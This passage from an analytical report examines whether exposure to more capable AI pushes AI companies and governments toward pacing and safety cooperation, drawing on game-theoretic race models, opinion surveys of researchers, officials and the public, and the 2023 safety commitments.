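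But seeing more capable AI may also make the prize look bigger. Suppose a demonstration convinces both companies that p is 20%, when they had thought it was 15%. If V is still 10, p is now above the threshold and they could agree to pace. If the demonstration also convinces them that V is 20, the threshold rises to 25%, and they keep racing even though they are more worried than before. Once p is above 50%, however, no prize is large enough to justify racing against a company that paces, because pacing already secures half the prize.

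Researchers disagree about which side of the threshold the real race is on. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because it would threaten the survival of the states taking part. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) used a similar two-country model and found that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, but that countries may still race.

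Executives' support for a joint pause does not show whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so," and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want everyone to pause, but it would then break the agreement, and its chief executive would be unlikely to admit that in an interview.

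### When only one company is convinced

Suppose company A has seen something in its own laboratory that convinces it that p is 30%, while company B still thinks p is 10%. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, because racing gives it −2.5 and pacing alone gives it −6. A therefore behaves as it did before, even though its estimate of p has tripled. If A wrongly assumes that B also thinks p is 30%, it will pace alone and get −6, the worst result in the table.

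B might also be convinced without A knowing it. A would then pace only if it thought B was at least 47% likely to pace. A demonstration that both companies watch together could therefore achieve more than two equally frightening ones in separate laboratories, because each company would know what the other had seen.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, anticipated this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They pointed out that a company that sees less risk also sees less downside to exploiting a careful rival. The rival then trusts that company less and becomes more afraid of being overtaken by it. They expected cooperation to be harder when the leading companies were close together, because doing slightly less safety work could then change who was ahead.

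They identified five things that make a company more willing to cooperate:

- It is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- It gains more if everyone cooperates.
- It loses less if it cooperates and the others don't.
- It gains less by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- It loses more if nobody cooperates.

More dangerous AI does not move all five in the same direction. In the two-company game, raising p from 10% to 30% makes mutual racing worse and removes the gain from exploiting a rival, which both encourage cooperation. But it also triples the loss to a company that paces alone, from 2 to 6, which makes pacing riskier for a company that doubts its rival will pace too.

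Askell and colleagues also asked why companies in other industries, such as pharmaceuticals, do not compete by making ever less safe products, even though they too gain by reaching the market early. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. A law could do the same in the two-company game. If the government imposed a fine of 5 on any company that raced, even at a 10% risk a lone racer would expect 2 instead of 7, and two racers would expect −2.5 each. Pacing would be better whatever the other company did, and neither company would have to trust its rival or believe in the danger.

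### Knowing how close a rival is

A new AI model also shows competitors how far its developer has got. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that knowing about competitors' progress can make a race more dangerous.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

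A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, represents the importance of skill relative to cutting corners. When μ is large, skill matters more.

With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team has an even chance of winning if neither knows even its own capability. A team that lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it makes a disaster 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Lowering safety therefore brings no net benefit, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

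If each team knows only its own capability, less capable teams take more risk. A team's best choice is a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team with the maximum capability of 2 takes every precaution and a team with a capability of 0.5 takes a quarter of them. The more capable team always wins, with an average capability of 4/3 and an average safety level of 2/3, which leaves a disaster risk of 1/3.

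If both teams know both capabilities, the outcome depends only on the gap between them. To overtake the leader, the weaker team must make its safety lower than the leader's by more than the gap. It considers losing no better than a disaster, so it will give up almost all its safety to win. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its own safety no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.25 and the risk of disaster is 75%. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

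The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Also knowing about the other team increases the risk only in some circumstances. In the last row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, publishing every team's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With μ = 2 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60% under complete ignorance.

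The result doesn't contradict Sutskever, because every team in this model knows from the start exactly what risk it is taking and so learns nothing about the danger of AI. It does mean that a demonstration that frightens two companies could also show them that they are nearly tied, which would push them to be less cautious.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes one assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that the team with the highest score always wins. Because research involves luck, a higher score in the newer model only makes winning more likely, and a number called decisiveness, m, sets how much more likely. With a lead of 0.25, a team wins about 62% of the time when m is 2 and about 92% when m is 10.

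This change can reverse the result about public knowledge. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where states are bitter rivals, knowing each other's capability makes the race more dangerous if m is above about 6 and safer if m is lower. States cut corners when they learn they are close together, but compete less when they learn they are far apart. When luck matters, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, so the second effect is stronger.

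Emery-Xu and colleagues see the calming effect in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but everyone knows how far behind the nuclear powers they would start, so they have little reason to race. In the missile race of the 1950s, by contrast, neither side knew the other's real strength. In 1957, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned that this was wrong, it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Americans might not have hurried if the Soviets had backed up their boasts with evidence. It seems at least as likely that accurate figures would have calmed the Americans by showing that they were not behind.

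Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to see a race as more decisive when progress looks fast and certain. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942, the uncertainty had fallen enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased its spending. More capable AI could have a similar effect if it makes the remaining path to AGI look short and clear.

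### How bad losing control would have to seem

In these two models, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two states can each race toward superintelligence or observe a moratorium. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI and both states suffer. A state that pauses moves more slowly, but if it still wins, it does so without that risk.

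The most important number in their model is C, the perceived cost of losing control, which they measure against the benefit of a safe win. If C is 3, a state thinks losing control would be three times as bad as winning safely would be good. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where luck matters little, their formulas give three results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
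- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

The last result is impossible in the two-company game, where a company that paces alone does not reduce the risk. Here, pacing alone reduces the risk slightly, because there is no catastrophe if the cautious state wins. When one of two equal states stops racing, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%. A state would give up that much of its chance of winning only to avoid an outcome it considered terrible.

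The thresholds are sensitive to the other assumptions. If the loser still gets 30% of the benefit, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If luck matters twice as much, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races is then less likely to win.

The outcome also depends on whether the states are equally capable. Suppose C is 2 and one state has a lead slightly larger than the advantage its rival could gain by racing. The leader will pause, since it will probably win anyway, but the follower will race to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". If the states were equally capable, the same level of concern would be enough for both to pause, provided they trusted each other.

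States can act only on their estimate of C, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this estimate is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, an American executive order and the founding of AI safety institutes by governments. But C is the ratio of the harm from losing control to the benefit of winning, so if more capable AI makes both look twice as large, the estimate stays the same. Their evidence is all about fear, and they offer nothing comparable on how much governments now value winning. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

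*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model of a race where the winner takes almost everything, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a player waits. A greater risk even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy an AI that they expect to leave them worse off.

The two-company game shows one way this can happen. Against a rival that is certain to race, a company expects to lose Cp whether it races or not, so even a very large C doesn't affect its choice. A company will hold back out of fear only if it thinks doing so will reduce the danger, either directly or by persuading its rival to hold back too.

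In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model too, companies race once the market passes a critical size, even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

### When rivals can respond to each other

Models that give companies a single choice between racing and pacing make cooperation harder than it is in reality, where companies can watch each other and change their minds. Askell and colleagues noted that repeated dealings make cooperation easier, since a company can build trust early and knows that its rivals can retaliate, but also that very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a single choice. Recursive self-improvement might therefore leave companies less time to build trust when they are starting to see why they need it.

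The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) developed the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* in response to that September's calls to pace frontier AI development. Each of two firms chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete stop to full speed, while safety research advances at a constant rate slower than full speed. A disaster can happen only when the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

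If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. In one example, the moderate range runs from a hazard rate of 0.5 to 1. Faster safety research lowers both ends of this range, so firms become willing to pace at a lower level of risk.

In this model, high risk ends the race because only the leader creates danger. The leader can stop and wait for safety research while its rival catches up without adding danger. This result is close to what Sutskever predicted, and it holds even if the firms care only about profit.

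But the leader will wait only if safety research is not too far behind. If it is, waiting means losing too much growth, and stopping doesn't remove the risk from existing AI, so the leader keeps racing. Companies that become convinced of the danger late may therefore no longer find pacing worthwhile, which is a reason not to delay agreements until AI is more powerful.

Secrecy makes pacing harder at moderate risk. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed delay. If safety research moves at half speed and the delay is six months, a firm that cheats can gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. Beyond a certain delay, a firm does better by cheating, and the agreement fails. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators to shorten the delay.

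Knowing about rivals usually makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong's model, where teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it helps firms cooperate because they can start racing to punish a cheat, but only if they find out in time.

Even so, transparency doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that cannot restart once they stop, where each suspects the other is a type that never stops. With low trust, they race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. Detecting a stop faster can make things worse at moderate trust, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is very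 fast.

### What the models leave out

All these models take the players' beliefs about the danger as given, and none describes how an engineer or a minister forms those beliefs by watching a new system. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits, which rules out the case where only one is convinced of the danger. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work.

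The models also treat each company or country as a single decision-maker. In practice, a company's safety researchers may want to slow down while its sales staff want to race, and a government's leaders may think mainly about the next election. Seeing a powerful system could change who gets their way, even if it changed nobody's mind. Most of the models have only two players, although an agreement between two companies is less useful if a third can overtake them both.

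Cooperation is also rarely a choice between two clear options. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can invest in safety to different degrees, break an agreement without meaning to, or disagree about whether anyone has broken it. They also treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They consider this too pessimistic and warn that treating companies this way can help make it true. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about the harm to society.

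Nobody can measure most of the numbers that determine the outcome. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers, but there is no comparable source for how bad a government thinks losing control would be. The models can therefore show that a threshold exists, but not whether companies or governments have reached it.

Real people may not calculate the way these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people played a simplified AI race and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, while falling behind kept players choosing the unsafe option. Appetite for risk alone did not explain players' behavior, which also depended on what their opponent did and how they had played in the early rounds.

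## Do people who have seen more capable AI judge it more dangerous?

Sutskever's prediction requires that seeing more capable AI convinces people it is dangerous. Surveys taken as the systems improved only partly support this. After ChatGPT appeared, AI researchers expected human-level AI much sooner but did not think it more likely to end in catastrophe. American officials and the American public became more worried in 2023. The public's level of worry has stayed about the same since, although more than twice as many people now use ChatGPT.

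### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

AI researchers are among the people best placed to recognize a new capability. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They ran the survey in the fall of 2023. AI Impacts had run a very similar one 14 months earlier, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the two surveys allow a comparison of researchers' views before and after those releases.

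Both surveys asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for an even chance of this moved from 2060 to 2047. Between 2016 and 2022, it had moved by only one year. Estimates of the danger barely changed:

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
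| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Chance that this happens because people cannot control advanced AI | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Average chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Share of researchers who put that chance at 10% or more | 48% | 38% |

The comparison is rough because only 149 people answered the main extinction question in 2022, and only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. Judging by how widely the answers varied, the true average could have risen by about four percentage points without the surveys detecting it. But if the new systems had badly frightened researchers, the surveys should have picked it up.

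The dates are unreliable because they vary with the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines could take over every occupation, instead of every task, the forecast was 2116. That forecast had also moved earlier, from 2164, so the shift does not depend on one wording.

After a year of surprises, researchers still disagreed about whether AI progress should slow down. About 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% preferred faster progress, and 27% chose the current speed. About 70% thought society should give AI safety research more priority, only slightly more than in 2022.

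### Why a closer date need not mean a greater risk

The extinction questions in the table have no deadline, so a researcher who thinks human-level AI has a 5% chance of wiping out humanity can conclude that it will arrive 13 years earlier than they previously expected and still answer 5%.

The risk within a given period does rise. If this researcher used to think there was a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2047 and now thinks there is a 50% chance, the risk from AI built by then goes up from 2% to 2.5%. A politician or a parent might reasonably care more about this nearer-term risk than about the total.

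The earlier arrival of capable AI increases the total risk only if people would have used the lost years to make it safer. It therefore gives people a very good reason to become more pessimistic if they think the control problem needs decades of research, but no reason if they think the problem is easy or that nobody will work on it until the last moment.

For cooperation, the difference matters because a closer date also brings the prize closer, which can encourage racing.

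### Three scientists and the same systems

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio say that recent systems changed their minds about how dangerous AI is.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. MIT Technology Review reported that GPT-4 in particular had made him reconsider. He had never doubted the method, and in a 2018 lecture he was already saying that language systems worked much better without built-in linguistic knowledge, according to an excerpt from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026).

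Bengio dates his change of mind to the months after ChatGPT's release. In July 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could be years or a couple of decades away. He worried most about it arriving within about five years, because that would leave too little time to prepare.

LeCun saw the same systems and was not persuaded. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that LeCun considers the probability of an AI catastrophe, nicknamed "P(doom)", to be effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun's position under the heading "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". If that is his reason, a more capable model gives him no cause to worry, because he already accepts that such models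 are possible and doubts only that people would build dangerous ones.

Field surveyed AI experts to find out why they disagree so much. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but had had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, they also fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. A new model that works by itself for a day would look like a better tool to the first camp and a more worrying agent to the second.

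Grace and colleagues similarly found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates of it. That could be because the arguments are persuasive, or because worried people spend more time thinking about them.

Some direct evidence suggests that arguments can change people's views of AI risk without their seeing a new system. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard event on the subject. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates, but self-described experts did not. The attendees chose to come, started with a median ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023, and answered again immediately afterward, so the effect might not last or appear in a more skeptical audience. Still,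 the result is some evidence against Sutskever's view that reading or hearing about AI cannot compare with seeing it.

### Forecasters expected less than they got

Surveying the same people repeatedly avoids the problem of comparing different samples. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with proven records of accurate prediction). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026.

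Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's ratings changed little, though about 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point.

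These people had come to think AI would matter more, but that doesn't mean they thought it more dangerous. In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, a separate group, users of the prediction website Metaculus, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at an average of 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

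The panel's median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. That date is not comparable with the 2047 that researchers gave in 2023 for machines that could do every task, because the panel had to predict when most of its own members would agree that AGI existed, and people may take years to agree. The institute had already corrected its account of an earlier result after readers pointed out that this type of question measures what people think others will say.

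Panelists also predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete at least 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Claude Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

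Underestimating AI progress was a common mistake. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, but even he had predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

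AI experts did better than superforecasters in Todd's comparison, though both groups expected too little. In an older contest, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found, however, that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

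Leaders of AI companies, who see new models first, were slightly too optimistic in their forecasts. They might have forecast better because they had seen more, or because they always talk up their products and events happened to come close to their claims.

The evidence that people now think AI will be more important than they used to think is much better than the evidence that they fear it more. If every unexpected gain in ability made people more afraid, those who follow AI most closely should have steadily raised their estimates of the chance of catastrophe over these years.

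### American local officials in 2022 and 2023

Elected officials changed more than researchers did. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release.

In 2022, 37% thought the overall effect of AI up to 2100 would be positive and 35% thought it would be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It grew more among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, than among Democrats, from 75% to 84%.

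This is the best survey evidence for Sutskever's claim, because officials became more worried and also changed the policy they supported. But ChatGPT was only one of several influences on them. Hundreds of scientists and executives publicly warned of extinction from AI in May 2023, while the second survey was under way, and newspapers covered AI constantly. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such influences, so officials' answers could have changed even if they had never used a chatbot.

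Republicans and Democrats expected mostly similar effects from AI, but Democrats were more willing to regulate it. So people who agree about a danger may still disagree about what to do.

Local officials have little power over frontier AI companies. In these surveys, 57% of them thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make them. Hatz and colleagues think it reasonable to expect further large jumps in support for regulation as AI advances, but the American public's views since 2023 give some reason to doubt this.

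### The public's concern jumped once

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The first three rows below show the share who were more concerned and come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The last row comes from Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

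| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults: more concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| All adults: have used ChatGPT | – | – | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |

Americans' concern about AI rose by 14 points in one year. Only 18% had used ChatGPT by then, so many of the newly worried had probably heard about it but not used it. Over the next three years, the share who had used it more than doubled and AI systems became much more capable, but overall concern was the same at the end of that period as at the start.

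Although the total stayed level, people aged 18 to 29 became 13 points more likely to be mainly concerned between 2023 and 2026, while people aged 50 to 64 became 12 points less likely. Habituation might explain the fall in concern among the older group but not the rise among the younger one, which built up over several years, as Grace's account predicts. Much of the younger group's concern may be about work. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

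Pew's question is about daily life, and people can answer "more concerned" because of job losses, fake videos or the end of humanity. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) measured perceived danger more directly and found that Americans saw AI as a greater threat in 2023 than in 2021, which fits the early part of Pew's trend.

In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 63% told Pew in February 2026 that it was advancing too quickly. But Americans don't necessarily make AI a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters presented in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A politician would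 conclude from these figures that many voters fear AI but put little pressure on politicians to act.

A sharper comparison comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July, before and after Anthropic's April announcement of what Claude Mythos could do. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports no significant change in the share who expected AI to harm the country, which fell by 1.4 points, or in the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it, which rose by 3.4. Respondents did change their minds about some AI issues. The largest shift was apparently in opposition to new data centers in their own areas, which rose by 12.5 points.

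### Are frequent users less worried?

Surveys often find that people who use AI a lot are calmer about it. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 71% of daily users of generative AI thought it was just another advancement that humans would learn to use, compared with 35% of those who never used it, according to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025).

Annenberg's June and July 2026 figures show where AI users and non-users differ. Light users are people who had used AI at most a few times in the past month, and heavy users are those who had used it many times or almost daily.

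| Share who say that... | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect on the country will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Its effect on education will be negative | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Its effect on jobs will be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Its effect on privacy and data security will be negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| The government has done too little to regulate it | 71% | 70% | 63% |

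Heavy users were as worried as everyone else about jobs and privacy, but their overall judgment of AI differed. Among heavy users, 44% expected AI to improve education, compared with 14% of non-users. This suggests that heavy users see more benefits rather than fewer dangers. Most of them still want more regulation.

None of these comparisons can show how using AI affects a person's views of it. People who like AI are more likely to try it, so users and non-users would hold different views even if use had no effect. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) makes this point about its own analysis of Pew data. Age also complicates the comparisons, because Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, and the youngest adults are also the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

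A Danish study shows how misleading such a comparison can be. In *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues (2025) followed 5,899 people with an average age of 65, about half of whom had diabetes. They asked them in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, and again in 2024 whether they thought the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed its risks.

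Of the people surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, 1,195 had used ChatGPT by 2024. That year, 55.7% of these users saw mainly benefits, compared with 29.3% of non-users. In 2022, before any of them could have tried ChatGPT, the figures for the same two groups were 61.5% and 35.1%. The gap was 26.4 points both times, so the 2024 gap is not evidence that using ChatGPT made people more positive.

Opinion had become more negative by 5.8 points in both groups. Among people who started out undecided, 29% of those who tried ChatGPT came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of those who did not. Isaksen and colleagues conclude that trying such tools could reduce skepticism, but they acknowledge that news coverage or other experiences might explain the difference.

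Studies that follow users over time also suggest that people's feelings about AI fade. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 users for more than a year. They reported depending on AI more, while their positive and negative attitudes toward it both weakened. This is consistent with habituation, but the sample was small and had no comparison group of non-users. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) found that staff at a state transportation department worried less about accuracy and privacy after trying Microsoft's Copilot assistant, but some of their other concerns grew.

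Only a randomized experiment can separate the effect of using AI from differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, ran one in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience with chatbots. They assigned 220 participants to have either a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or no conversation.

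The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and gave them a more critical, realistic idea of its abilities. It also reduced their fear of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones, and it did not change how hopeful they were about AI's effect on society. Hands-on experience therefore mostly changed people's views of the chatbot itself, and in the opposite direction from what Sutskever expects.

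Sutskever could fairly answer that a short chat with a mistake-prone GPT-3.5 assistant does not give people an experience of powerful AI. In a closer test of his claim, researchers would randomly assign some people to watch an AI system break into a well-defended network and others to read an account of the same attack. Several months later, they would ask both groups how dangerous they thought AI was and what they would give up to make it safer.

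## Why did safety agreements follow GPT-4 in 2023, and competition in 2025?

No experiment has tested whether experience with more capable AI makes developers and policymakers more cooperative about risk. The nearest substitute is to compare how companies and governments behaved after two jumps in what AI could do. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. By the end of 2023, the leading AI companies had made safety promises to the White House, and 28 countries, including China and the United States, had jointly warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched a leading American model. That year, the US government dropped its main order on AI safety, refused to join an international statement on AI and set out to stop American states from regulating it.

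If more capable AI reliably made people more cooperative, the 2025 response should have been at least as cooperative as the 2023 one. The order of events rules out one popular explanation for the difference, but not several others.

### The agreements of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), an open letter dated eight days after GPT-4's release, asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. OpenAI had written in February that it might at some point be important to limit the growth in computing power used for new models, and the letter said that point had come. A week after the letter, Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the heads of two smaller AI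 companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later passed 31,000.

The signers argued that a pause was possible by listing technologies that society had already paused, including gain-of-function research on viruses. A few months earlier, Soares had cited the same research as an example of governments failing to act. Both views had some support, because the US government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014 and resumed in 2017.

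The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter, which called for restraint that would have required sacrifices. Two months later, all three signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for any specific action from them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Hinton, Bengio and Sutskever among the signers, and Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signers in total. Meta's leaders did not sign, and CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon on the list.

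Next, in July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks and attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. This also served the companies' commercial interests, since the weights are among their most valuable assets. None of the promises limited what a company could train or how fast.

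Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Sutskever soon cited as evidence for his prediction. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), the companies planned to share information about risks, coordinate safety research and build a public library of tests. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, thought it might be the first true AI lobby. Membership was open to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, which the founders defined as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Four months earlier, the open letter had asked companies to stop training such models.

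On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government (Defense One, 2024).

Much of the rest of the order gave instructions to federal agencies. The White House told the Department of Homeland Security to assess within 180 days whether AI could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It also ordered a screening system for companies that make synthetic DNA, so that they would notice a customer ordering parts of a dangerous virus. Researchers who wanted federal money for the life sciences would have to buy from companies that followed the system.

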